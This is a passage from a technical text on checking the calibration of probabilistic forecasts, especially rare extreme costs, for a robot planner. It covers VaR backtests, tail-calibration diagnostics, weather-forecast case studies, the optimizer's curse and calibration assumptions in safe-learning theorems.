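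Braun and colleagues recommend the absolute gap as the default because it is easier to estimate with a classifier. For a rare but severe failure, the squared gap is the better choice if the classifier can identify the states where it occurs.

### Testing whether misses cluster in time

Banks have a similar measurement problem. A value-at-risk estimate is a loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small probability, such as 1% on a given day. It is an upper quantile of loss, like the upper quantile of cost in the robot's rule. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) describes US rules under which regulators counted how often a bank's losses exceeded its estimates over 250 trading days. Five or more exceedances increased the capital the bank had to hold.

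The standard test of the count comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. If x of n outcomes exceed a quantile that they should exceed with probability p, the statistic is

LR_uc = 2 × [x ln(x/(np)) + (n − x) ln((n − x)/(n(1 − p)))]

For a correct model, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in large samples. On the robot's full test set, 500 of 10,000 overshoots exceed their predicted 95% quantiles, so the statistic is zero and the model passes. Among the 100 boundary transitions, 90 overshoots exceed their quantiles, and the statistic is about 475.

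Peter Christoffersen's test, published in 1998, also checks whether misses are independent over time. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, uses the same distinction between the number of misses and their independence to classify such tests. Let π₀ be the observed miss rate after a hit, π₁ the rate after a miss, and π the overall rate. If n_ij is the number of times that result i is followed by result j, with 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, then the likelihood of the sequence is

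L(a, b) = (1 − a)^n₀₀ × a^n₀₁ × (1 − b)^n₁₀ × b^n₁₁

and the independence statistic is LR_ind = 2 × [ln L(π₀, π₁) − ln L(π, π)]. Adding it to Kupiec's statistic gives a joint test, with a threshold of 5.99.

This test can find the robot's fault without anyone defining groups of states first, because near-constraint states occur in runs. Suppose the 100 boundary transitions come from eight unbroken approaches. The chance of a miss is then about 18% after another miss but only 4% after a hit, and the independence statistic is roughly 125. The engineers must keep the transitions in their original order and exclude pairs that span two episodes. A significant result shows that misses cluster, but the cause could be a wet floor instead of the boundary.

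Both tests are weak when misses are rare. If outcomes exceed a 99% quantile twice as often as they should, Kupiec's test with a sample of 250 cases detects this only about 24% of the time. A correct quantile would produce an average of 2.5 misses in that sample, so there are also hardly any pairs of consecutive misses from which to estimate clustering.

Lopez measured this weakness by simulating returns whose volatility changed over time. Each test used 250 days of data and had a false-alarm rate of 5%. One wrong model always predicted a Gaussian with the correct long-run variance, much like the climatological forecaster. Kupiec's test rejected it in 21% of simulations and the joint test in 25%. For a model that estimated volatility from recent returns, the rejection rates were only 5% and 7%, although its volatility estimates were close to the truth. The rejection rates were highest, at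 82% and 92%, for a model whose tails were too heavy, which made its estimates too cautious.

### No test can certify coverage everywhere

A test can show that coverage is uneven but cannot prove that it is correct at every state, partly because the test data may not include the states where coverage is wrong. If those states make up one in 10,000, a test set of 10,000 independent transitions has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would still encounter one about every 17 minutes on average.

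More data shrinks the region where poor coverage can go undetected, but never to zero, which is why the impossibility theorems for coverage guarantees apply to data sets of any size. An ERT near zero may also mean only that the classifier was too weak to find the pattern. Romano and colleagues give the same caution about worst-slab coverage, since a model can have good coverage on every slab but poor coverage in a region of another shape.

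## Calibration for extreme costs

Near-constraint states are rare inputs, so the engineers can collect more of them by driving the robot to the boundary. Very high costs are rare outcomes that can also follow from ordinary states, as when a wheel locks on open floor, and the engineers learn which transitions had one only afterwards. This makes it easy to design a test of extreme costs that even a perfect model would fail.

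### The forecaster's dilemma

Even a perfect forecast can have 0% coverage among crossings, or among any group of very high costs. If cost is standard Gaussian and the forecast is exactly right, the forecast's 95% quantile (1.645) covers none of the costs above 2.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy. In their simulation of 10,000 rounds, each outcome comes from a Gaussian with mean m and variance 2/3, and m varies from round to round with variance 1/3. The perfect forecaster knows m. The unconditional forecaster predicts a standard Gaussian every time. The "extremist" knows m but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives each forecaster's average CRPS (lower is better).

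| Forecaster | All outcomes | Outcomes above 1.64 only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. High outcomes come mostly from rounds in which the noise was high, which no forecaster could have predicted. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's predicted mean averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. The effect disappears when outcomes are nearly predictable, because there is little noise to select on.

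It also appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US inflation and economic growth from 1985 to 2011. When they kept only the quarters with the highest inflation, about a tenth of the total, all four models seemed better at predicting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives a simple supermarket example. Sales can't be negative, so every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast that was too high, however good the forecasting system. The same is true of every time step with zero cost. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast and then averaging the outcomes. Calibration determines what outcomes to expect after a given forecast, but not the average forecast before a given outcome, which also depends on how common each kind of case is.

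Groups must therefore depend only on what is known before the outcome. To study high costs themselves, the engineers have to condition the forecast on the event used to select those costs. If they keep only costs above 2, they should compare them with the part of the predictive distribution above 2, rescaled to have total probability 1. For the standard Gaussian, the 95% quantile of that part is 3.05, and if the model is correct, 95% of the selected costs fall below it.

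### Occurrence and severity

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into diagnostics. It splits the forecast of an extreme cost into how often the cost exceeds a threshold t and by how much.

The occurrence ratio checks how often:

occurrence ratio = (number of cases with y > t) / Σ (1 − F(t))

The sum adds the predicted probabilities of exceeding t across all cases. Suppose t is at the boundary line, the probabilities sum to 40 over the robot's 10,000 transitions, and the robot crosses the line 100 times. The ratio is 100/40 = 2.5, so the robot crosses 2.5 times as often as predicted. If the forecasts were right and the transitions independent, the count would have a standard deviation of at most √40, or about 6.3, so a count of 100 is more than nine standard deviations above the predicted 40.

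The excess PIT checks how far the cost goes. It uses only the cases with y above t:

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

The excess PIT is the ordinary PIT computed within the predicted tail. With a predicted mean of −10 cm and a standard deviation of 4 cm, an overshoot of 2 cm has an ordinary PIT value of 0.999 but an excess PIT of 0.78. Given a crossing, the predicted probability of an overshoot of 2 cm or less is 78%. If the predicted tail has the right shape, excess PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1.

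If the true standard deviation is 7 cm, the model gets both parts wrong. The occurrence ratio is about 12, and 33% of crossings have an excess PIT above 0.95, when 5% should.

The combined ratio puts the two parts into one curve:

R(u) = (number of cases with y > t and z ≤ u) / Σ (1 − F(t))

For a calibrated tail, R(u) should be close to u for every u from 0 to 1. At u = 1 it equals the occurrence ratio, so in the example with 100 crossings the curve ends at 2.5 instead of 1. A single point on the curve can match the calibrated value even when the tail is miscalibrated. If only 20 of those 100 crossings had an excess PIT of 0.5 or less, R(0.5) would be 20/40 = 0.5, because the number of crossings is too high, the share of mild ones is too low, and the two errors cancel at that point.

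Allen and colleagues define tail calibration in the limit as t approaches the highest possible outcome, which no test set reaches. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, instead use a fixed threshold, chosen in advance because a decision depends on it. This definition is more natural for a robot with a cost limit. They also give a stricter form of the occurrence condition, which requires that among cases with a predicted exceedance probability of p, a fraction p exceed the threshold. The occurrence ratio checks only the total, so errors in different states can cancel.

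A forecast can have a correct occurrence ratio and still get severity wrong. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, each cost comes from an exponential distribution whose scale varies from case to case. The "misinformed" forecaster also predicts an exponential distribution, but draws its scale independently from the same collection. The predicted exceedance probabilities are right on average at every threshold. But the highest costs come mostly from cases with a large true scale, and the forecaster usually predicts an ordinary scale for them. Suppose the exponential rates (the inverses of the scales) follow a gamma distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. At the threshold that 1% of costs exceed, 77% of the exceedances land in the upper half of their predicted tails. This share approaches 100% as the threshold rises.

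### Passing one test and failing the other

A forecast can have a flat PIT histogram and still be miscalibrated in the tail. Allen and colleagues show this with an outcome that is uniform between 0 and 1. The forecaster tosses a coin and predicts a uniform distribution either from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 2. The PIT values are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 under the first forecast and from 0 to 0.5 under the second, so together they are exactly uniform.

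At a threshold of 0.9, which 10% of outcomes exceed, the lower forecast gives a 5% probability of exceedance and the higher one 55%, for an average of 30%. The occurrence ratio is therefore a third. Severity is also wrong, since 55% of the excess PIT values are below 0.1. The forecaster overstates the risk, which would be the safe direction for a robot. The misinformed forecaster shows that tail errors can also go in the other direction.

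Conversely, it is easy to construct a model that is calibrated in the tail but not overall. Allen and colleagues describe one whose predicted distribution is exactly right above 5, where the top 4% of outcomes fall, but which never predicts anything below 1, where 59% of outcomes fall. It passes every tail test at thresholds of 5 or more and fails the ordinary PIT test badly. Such a model might be acceptable for an agent that only needs to respect a limit of 5.

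A forecast that is calibrated in the tail overall but not in particular states is more worrying. Suppose again that costs are exponential, with rates drawn from the same gamma distribution as before, and that a climatological forecaster always predicts the overall distribution of costs. Its tail is calibrated because the overall distribution is correct. It always puts a 1% chance on a cost above 8.6, but the true chance is 0.02% in a state with an average cost of 1 and 11.5% in a state with an average cost of 4. Only about 2% of states have an average cost of 4 or more, so the overall ratio remains 1.

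To find this fault, Allen and colleagues bin the cases by the variable that controls the risk and compute the combined ratio in each bin. With three bins and a million simulated cases, the climatological forecaster clearly failed and the ideal one passed. The robot's engineers could bin by distance from the boundary, but that would divide an already small number of exceedances among the bins.

Binning by state isn't always enough. Another of their forecasters makes an error that depends only on a coin toss. At high thresholds, its exceedance probability is either half or one and a half times the true one, while its severity is exactly right. The two errors average out, so the tail passes the calibration check at every high threshold, even though the real risk is twice the forecast in half of the cases.

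### Scoring rules cannot identify a wrong tail

It might seem that a good enough score under a proper scoring rule would guarantee a good tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that it doesn't. For any proper score with finite expected values, and any true distribution G, the argument is as follows:

1. Take a distribution H with a heavier tail than G.
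2. Form a new forecast that mixes H with weight λ and G with weight 1 − λ.
3. However small λ is, H dominates the mixture far enough out, so the mixture has the wrong kind of tail.
4. The mixture's expected score is worse than G's by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number, which is the penalty for predicting G when H is true.
5. Reducing λ makes this difference as small as one likes.

For example, a light cost distribution might be exponential with mean 1, and a heavy one might be the same except that one cost in 1,000 comes from an exponential distribution with mean 100. The chance of a cost above 20 is 2 in a billion under the light distribution and about 1 in 1,200 under the heavy one.

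If the heavy distribution is true and the model predicts the light one, its expected CRPS is only about 0.01% worse than that of a perfect forecast. The logarithmic score rises more, from 1.01 to 1.10. But the whole increase comes from the one case in 1,000, and a test set of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no such case.

Using several scores at once doesn't solve the problem. Allen and colleagues prove that a collection of proper scores that always separated a wrong heavy tail from the truth by some margin would also have to give infinite penalties in the opposite direction. Such a collection would be useless for ranking imperfect forecasts. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) therefore warns that small differences in expected scores need not mean similar tails.

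The theorem concerns properties of the extreme tail, such as how fast it decays or where it ends. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often care about less extreme quantities, such as a high quantile or the average cost beyond it (conditional value at risk), and these are easier to score. The pinball loss is a valid score for a 95% quantile. Conditional value at risk can't be scored alone, but it can be scored jointly with the quantile. The theorem therefore matters much less for an agent whose rule uses the 95% quantile than for one that needs the probability of a cost ten times its limit.

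Weighted scores are a partial remedy. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the part of the integral above a threshold r:

twCRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz, for z from r upwards

This score is proper because it uses every case, including those in which the outcome stayed below r. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, with r at 1.64, it restored the correct ranking of the three forecasters, with scores of 0.018 for the perfect one, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist.

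Weighted scores become unreliable when r is so high that few outcomes exceed it. If none do, the score reduces to the integral of (1 − F(z))² above r, which favours the forecast that gives high costs the least probability, regardless of the true distribution. Lerch and colleagues found this effect in samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, their tests favoured a Gaussian-tailed forecast more often and a better, heavier-tailed one less often. This error is dangerous for a safety limit because it understates the probability of exceeding the limit. Weighted scores are best reserved for comparing models at thresholds that many outcomes exceed.

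### Rain, wind and heat

Most of the evidence on real models comes from weather forecasting, which has large archives that robotics lacks. Allen and colleagues tested one-day rainfall forecasts at 112 stations in central Europe, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations from 2017 and 2018. They used thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles.

They compared two statistical corrections of the same physics-based forecasts. One used a logistic distribution, which has a fairly light tail. The other used a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which is designed for extremes. Both improved overall calibration considerably, and the logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better. But the logistic version's tail was much too light. At 10 and 15 mm it failed tests of both occurrence and severity, with p-values of practically zero.

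The GEV version did better, though not perfectly. Its p-values at the three thresholds were 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 for occurrence, and 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 for severity. The 0.83 may partly reflect a weaker test, since only about 400 observations exceeded 15 mm. The tests also assumed independent cases, but a single storm can bring rain to many stations, which makes small p-values too likely. When Allen and colleagues gave each station its own threshold, the corrected forecasts again had tails that were too light.

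Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, studied three-day wind forecasts for 124 UK stations, with a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile. They trained the same neural network 100 times with the CRPS as the loss, varying only the random starting weights and the random order of training. The 100 networks had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tails ranged from reasonably calibrated to severely miscalibrated. So a tail check on one trained network is weak evidence about another, even if the code and data are identical.

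The study then changed the training loss in two ways. One added a penalty for tail miscalibration, measured as the average distance between the diagonal and a curve much like R(u). The other added the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table gives the percentage change in each measure relative to training with the plain CRPS, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | Addition to the loss | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
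| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model, truncated Gaussian forecast | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| Linear model, truncated Gaussian forecast | Weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Neural network, truncated Gaussian forecast | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| Neural network, truncated Gaussian forecast | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative network, sampled forecast | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
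| Generative network, sampled forecast | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

The linear model's overall miscalibration rose by 187%, but it was small to begin with, and in absolute terms the tail improved by more than the rest got worse. The weighted CRPS gave steadier results, greatly improving the tail in all three models while making the rest only slightly worse. This is consistent with Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem, because a weighted score can improve the predicted tail where there are data, even though it cannot be used to verify the tail beyond them.

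Shahroudi and Kull report a similar trade-off when they adjust a finished model instead of retraining it. Across eight public datasets, correcting the tail separately gave better calibration at the threshold than ordinary PIT recalibration, but with some worsening of proper scores and overall calibration.

A current dispute about heat forecasts shows how much results depend on the choice of test. An evaluation published in 2026 found that AI weather models underestimate record-breaking heat compared with physics-based models. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that it compared different kinds of forecast. The AI models it tested predict an average, which is bound to be less extreme than most records. The physics-based forecast was a single simulated future, which can overshoot, and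 testing only on record-breaking days favours such a forecast.

They compared full probabilistic forecasts for 2022 instead, with thresholds fixed in advance from the climate of 1979 to 2017. At three days ahead, the European physics-based ensemble had an occurrence ratio of 1.14 for temperatures above the 90th percentile and 1.48 for records, so it understated the risk of records more. The ratio for Google's WeatherNext 2 stayed close to 1 throughout, at about 0.97 for records. A statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble had a ratio of 0.72 for records, so it predicted them about 1.4 times as often as they happened.

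The same study counted how many observed records were hotter than every member of an ensemble. That was true of 39–45% of records for the raw physics-based ensemble, 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 9–16% for the corrected ensemble. By this count the corrected ensemble looks as good as the AI model, because the count includes only days with records and so leaves out the corrected ensemble's false alarms.

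### How many trials a rare violation needs

If a violation has probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is 0.0497, so about 3,000 trials without a violation are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. When no violations occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million trials. If one violation occurs, the 1-in-1,000 bound requires about 4,740 trials instead of 3,000.

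A robot that makes ten decisions a second collects 3,000 time steps in five minutes, but steps within an episode may not be independent. If they aren't, the engineers should count episodes instead. The bound also applies only to the average violation rate over the conditions in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 trials start near the boundary and none of them has a violation, they show only that the violation rate there is below about 10%.

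Checking a predicted probability takes more data than bounding a rate. The relative error of an occurrence ratio based on k exceedances is roughly 1/√k, or 10% for 100 exceedances and 50% for four. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 1 in 1,000 at every step. In 10,000 independent transitions, the engineers would expect 10 exceedances. If they raise an alarm at 16 or more, they will do so 5% of the time when the model is correct and 84% of the time when the true risk is twice the prediction. With 1,000 transitions, they would expect one exceedance and could hardly detect such an error.

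Checking the calibration of severity takes even more data, because it uses only the exceedances. Shahroudi and Kull point out that with 20 exceedances, a ten-bin histogram of the excess PIT has about two cases per bin.

### Choosing a threshold and extrapolating beyond it

Allen and colleagues describe choosing a threshold as a compromise between reaching the real tail and keeping enough data. The wind study stopped at about the 97.5th percentile for lack of data, but it acknowledges that winds at that level don't necessarily cause damage.

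The boundary line is the obvious threshold for the robot's engineers, but they could also count near misses. If the model predicts a mean overshoot of −10 cm and a standard deviation of 4 cm, an overshoot above −2 cm is 3.7 times as likely as a crossing, so a threshold of −2 cm would provide more data. A good result at −2 cm doesn't guarantee a good result at the line. For example, the physics-based heat forecasts were only moderately wrong at the 90th percentile and much worse for records. It is safer to compute the ratio at several thresholds, chosen before looking at the outcomes, and check whether the ratio drifts as the threshold rises.

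Above the highest threshold with enough data, engineers have to extrapolate. Extreme value theory gives a formula for this. For a wide class of distributions, the excess x over a high threshold t approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(Y > t + x given Y > t) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the size of typical excesses, and the shape ξ sets how fast the tail decays. The tail is heavy and follows a power law when ξ is positive, is exponential when ξ = 0, and has an upper limit when ξ is negative. Allen and colleagues show that, under some further conditions, a forecast whose occurrence ratio is right in the limit is tail calibrated if and only if it also has the right shape and scale.

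The answer depends heavily on ξ, but the usual estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances. If 100 of 10,000 costs exceed the threshold and the estimate is 0, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2. The table gives the excess, in units of σ, at three levels of rarity.

| Cost exceeded once in | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
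| 1,000 steps | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 steps | 3.0 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 4.2 | 9.2 | 26.5 |

The estimates for 1 in 1,000 are close enough to be useful, but those for 1 in a million differ by a factor of six, even with σ treated as known. With these data, it is reasonable to extrapolate to events ten times rarer than exceeding the threshold, but extrapolating to events 10,000 times rarer is little better than guessing.

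Assuming a standard distribution instead hides this uncertainty. The truncated Gaussian had too light a tail for UK wind. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues suspect that the Gaussian in their corrected heat forecasts had a tail that was too heavy for record heat.

A fitted tail also depends on the mix of states in the data. In Allen and colleagues' exponential example, the tail is exponential in every state, but the overall distribution has ξ = 0.25. The cost exceeded once in a million steps is 122 for the overall distribution and 14 in a state with an average cost of 1. If the robot visits dangerous states more often than it did during testing, the overall tail changes and the old fit no longer applies. The formula also assumes that the largest costs follow the same pattern as moderately large ones, so excesses caused by ordinary variation in braking can't be used to estimate how far the robot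 would travel if the brakes failed.

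## What happens to calibration when a planner chooses the actions

A recorded test set measures calibration under the policy that collected the data. A planner, however, compares the predictions for many candidate actions and carries out one with low predicted cost and risk. It therefore tends to pick actions whose cost the model underestimates, and it can take the robot into states that were rare in the test set.

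### Picking the lowest prediction

Suppose the robot has ten candidate actions, each with a true overshoot of exactly −10 cm. The model's prediction errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 4 cm, and its predicted standard deviation is also 4 cm. Its 95% upper bound for each action is therefore the predicted overshoot plus 6.6 cm.

For an action picked at random, the bound holds 95% of the time. It fails only if the error is below −6.6 cm. But the planner picks the action with the lowest prediction, which here is the one with the most negative error. Its bound holds only if all ten errors are above −6.6 cm, and the probability of that is

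0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The lowest of the ten errors averages −6.2 cm, so the chosen action has an average predicted overshoot of −16.2 cm. Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse. With 100 candidates, the bound for the chosen action would hold only 0.6% of the time. A PIT histogram of all the candidates would still be flat, because the miscalibration appears only among the chosen actions.

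The effect is weaker if the errors are correlated or if part of the predicted variance is noise in the outcome. The chosen action's bound holds 75% of the time if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, and also if the errors are independent but half of the predicted variance is noise. The effect is small if the true costs differ by much more than the size of the prediction errors, because the action with the lowest true cost then usually has the lowest predicted cost too.

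The constraint-checking rule has the same weakness. Suppose ten actions each have a true 95% quantile 1 cm above the limit, and the model's estimates of those quantiles have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The rule correctly rejects any given action 69% of the time, but it accepts at least one of the ten 97.5% of the time.

A wider margin can restore 95% coverage for the action the planner chooses. With ten candidates whose errors are independent, the multiple of σ rises from 1.645 to about 2.6. With 1,000, it rises to about 3.9.

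Better forecasts can also solve the problem. A model that incorporated the fact that the ten costs are equal would average its ten estimates and give every action the same forecast. More generally, selection doesn't harm calibration if each forecast is the correct distribution given everything the planner uses to choose, including the predictions for the other actions, but ordinary coverage tests don't check for this.

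### Moving into rare states

In the robot's test set, 1% of states are near a constraint. The model's 90% intervals cover 10% of outcomes in those states and 90.8% elsewhere. Suppose a new planner earns more reward by cutting corners and spends 20% of its time near a constraint. If the model and its coverage in each group stay the same, overall coverage falls from 90% to 75%. If the planner spends half its time near a constraint, overall coverage falls to 50%.

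Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe how agents exploit errors in a learned model and then perform worse in the real world than the model predicts. Their bound on this shortfall depends on the largest mismatch between the real and modelled dynamics in the region the agent uses. They measure mismatch by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

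If the robot's model has the right spread near the boundary but a mean that is 11.7 cm too low, the distance there is 0.86. Those states add less than 0.01 to the test-set average. But a planner can return to this worst region repeatedly, so a low average doesn't show that the model is well calibrated on the states the planner visits.

The 75% figure came from reweighting the old test results, which assumes that coverage within each group stays the same. The planner can break that assumption by choosing actions near the boundary that the old policy seldom took. The engineers therefore need new data from runs with the planner, with each chosen action's forecast saved before the robot moves. On open floor, they can also let the robot carry out some randomly chosen candidates. If coverage is worse for the planner's choices than for the random ones, selection is a likely cause.

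Each retrained model can lead to a different policy, so engineers have to test calibration again. Malik and colleagues build recalibration into this cycle. Their agent collects data, adds them to its earlier data, splits everything into training and calibration sets, retrains and recalibrates the model, and acts again. When it acts with the new model, its calibration data still come from policies that used earlier models.

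### What a calibrated model guarantees about a policy's value

Malik and colleagues also prove a theorem about planning with a calibrated model. It applies to a finite set of states and a fixed policy. The value of a state is

V(s) = R(s) + γ × (average of V over the next state)

where R(s) is the reward and γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The value of the policy is the average of V over σ, the share of time the policy spends in each state in the long run. According to the theorem, replacing the real dynamics with a calibrated model leaves this value unchanged. The same argument works for expected cost.

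The proof has four steps:

1. Draw a state from σ, an action from the policy and a next state from the real dynamics. Calibration means that when the model gives next state j a probability of p, j follows a fraction p of the time.
2. Averaged over all these cases, the model's probability for j therefore equals the actual frequency of j.
3. The average of any function of the next state is then the same under the model and in reality. This includes V.
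4. The reward term is also the same, so the policy's value is too.

The published proof uses the model for only one step and the true V after that. The result still holds for a full rollout because σ is the policy's long-run distribution. Starting from σ, the real dynamics produce σ again, and the model also produces σ by step 2. In both cases, the policy's value is the average reward under σ divided by 1 − γ.

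This longer argument also shows that the requirement is weak, because it relies only on the model preserving the long-run frequencies. A model that ignores the state and the action and always predicts σ is calibrated and satisfies the theorem. Suppose the robot is past the line in 1% of time steps, each such step costs 1, and γ is 0.9. The policy's expected discounted cost is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and the constant model gives exactly this value. But it also predicts a 1% chance of being past the line at the next step whether the robot is parked in open space or accelerating towards the boundary. A planner that used this model with a 5% limit on that chance would accept both actions.

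Malik and colleagues recognise that such a model is useless and that forecasts also need to be sharp, but the theorem does not require sharpness.

The theorem assumes calibration on the states that the evaluated policy visits, so a planner that compares two policies needs a model that is calibrated for both. The data usually come from only one of them. The constant model predicts an expected cost of 0.1 for every policy, which is right for the policy that produced the data but may be wrong for any other.

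The theorem also doesn't hold under the quantile definition of calibration that Malik and colleagues use for continuous states. The unfocused forecaster described earlier has exactly uniform PIT values, but its forecasts imply an average squared outcome of 2.5 when the true average is 2. If cost were the square of the outcome, this forecaster would overestimate expected cost by 25%.

### Does recalibration improve decisions?

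The experiments by Malik and colleagues support recalibration better than the theorem does. One set used contextual bandits, in which an agent repeatedly sees a description of a situation and picks one of several options. The standard algorithm, LinUCB, picks the option with the highest upper quantile of predicted reward. The table gives the total reward over 2,000 rounds, averaged over ten trials.

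| Dataset | Original | Recalibrated | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear (synthetic) | 1,209.8 | 1,210.3 | 1,231.8 |
| Beta (synthetic) | 1,176.3 | 1,174.6 | 1,202.3 |
| Mushroom | 1,429.4 | 1,676.1 | 3,122.0 |
| Covertype | 558.1 | 677.8 | 1,200.0 |
| Adult | 131.3 | 198.9 | 1,200.0 |
| Census | 207.6 | 603.7 | 1,200.0 |

Recalibration made no difference on the synthetic data, where the algorithm's linear model was already suitable. It helped on the four real datasets, though the margins of error overlap for Mushroom. The recalibrated agents still earned only 17% to 56% of the best possible reward on those datasets, so calibration was not their main limitation.

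Another experiment used sales of 100 popular items from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. A neural network predicted demand, and a planner decided how much perishable stock to order. Each day, the planner compared 5,000 random five-day order sequences and placed the first order from the best one. The aim was to minimise the sum of wasted units and unmet demand. The simple rule in the table always stocks 1.5 times the expected demand.

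| | Original model | Recalibrated model | Simple rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units wasted | 3,148 | 7,466 | 13,699 |
| Units of unmet demand | 17,358 | 9,327 | 11,817 |
| Total loss | 20,506 | 16,793 | 25,516 |

The paper's text reports a 14% improvement from recalibration, but the totals imply 18%. Recalibration more than doubled waste but cut unmet demand by 46%, a net improvement under an objective that weighted the two equally. If waste had been a separate cost with a limit of 5,000 units, the original model's orders would have met the limit and the recalibrated model's would have exceeded it by 49%. The planner had no such limit, but the result shows that recalibration can raise reward and a particular cost at the same time.

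The third set of experiments used simulated robots and the ensemble planner of Chua and colleagues. Malik and colleagues added a recalibration layer for each state variable and refitted the layers after every trial. On HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot learns to run, the recalibrated planner came close to the best known reward after about 180,000 time steps. Malik and colleagues report that this took 50% fewer samples than the previous leading method. On the other two tasks, the recalibrated planner did at least as well as the original planner. The plots show the highest reward reached so far, averaged over ten trials, so they can't show whether performance later got worse.

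None of these experiments had a safety constraint or measured coverage in rare states. Malik and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated 90% region makes failure more likely when an agent relies on it to stay safe, but did not test this. They also note that an agent can still plan well with an uncalibrated model if the model ranks the actions correctly.

Marques and Berenson's later tests on partly slippery floors suggest that a single adjustment for all states may not be enough for safety.

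*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw risk scores by one constant fitted to held-out data. This leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so a planner that picks the action with the lowest risk makes the same choice. Scaling can change only decisions that compare a risk with a threshold. The paper sets its threshold by conformal prediction, with a guarantee on the calibration data, but that guarantee may not hold in the states the robot reaches once the safety system starts blocking actions.

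### The "calibrated model" in safety theorems

Many theorems about safe learning assume a "calibrated" or "well-calibrated" model, but they mean something much stronger than a straight calibration curve. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, require that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ βσ(s, a)

for every state s and action a, every predicted variable and every round of training. Here f is the true next state without noise, μ is the model's prediction, σ is the model's uncertainty about f due to limited data, and β is a multiplier that can grow from round to round.

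ActSafe tries a policy only if its worst-case expected cost, over all dynamics inside these bounds, is low enough. If the true dynamics are inside the bounds, a policy that is safe in the worst case is also safe in reality. The theorems need the strong assumption that the bounds hold for all actions at once, so that the bounds remain valid whichever action the planner chooses.

The probability 1 − δ is over the random training data. If δ is 5%, the bounds have a 95% chance of holding everywhere, whereas 95% average coverage allows them to fail in 5% of cases.

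This requirement is demanding for the robot's model. If the model's 4 cm standard deviation expressed only uncertainty about f, an error of 11.7 cm near the boundary would require β to be at least 2.9. Because the same β applies in every state, the margin on open floor would also grow from 6.6 to 11.7 cm. If the standard deviation near the boundary were only 0.1 cm, β would have to be at least 117.

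A model can have a perfect calibration curve even if no value of β satisfies the inequality. With unlimited data, the climatological forecaster has no uncertainty about the overall average and treats all variation as noise, so its σ is 0. Its prediction is still wrong in almost every state, so no β works. Conversely, a very large β can make the inequality true even when the model's stated probabilities are badly wrong.

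A large β also weakens the theorems. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) bounds the total reward that an agent loses while learning, and the bound contains β raised to the power of the episode length. With β = 3 and ten steps, that factor is 59,049.

### When the assumption is justified

The assumption is provable for Gaussian processes under certain conditions. For example, As and colleagues assume that the true dynamics belong to a class of functions defined by a known kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are. They also assume that the function's norm, which measures its complexity, is bounded, and that the noise is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere. Under these assumptions, a suitable β exists. *SOMBRL* (2025) relies on the same result.

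With the usual continuous kernels, every function in this class is continuous, so none can represent abrupt changes on contact. Data from safe states also can't confirm that the limit on the norm is right for states the robot has never visited.

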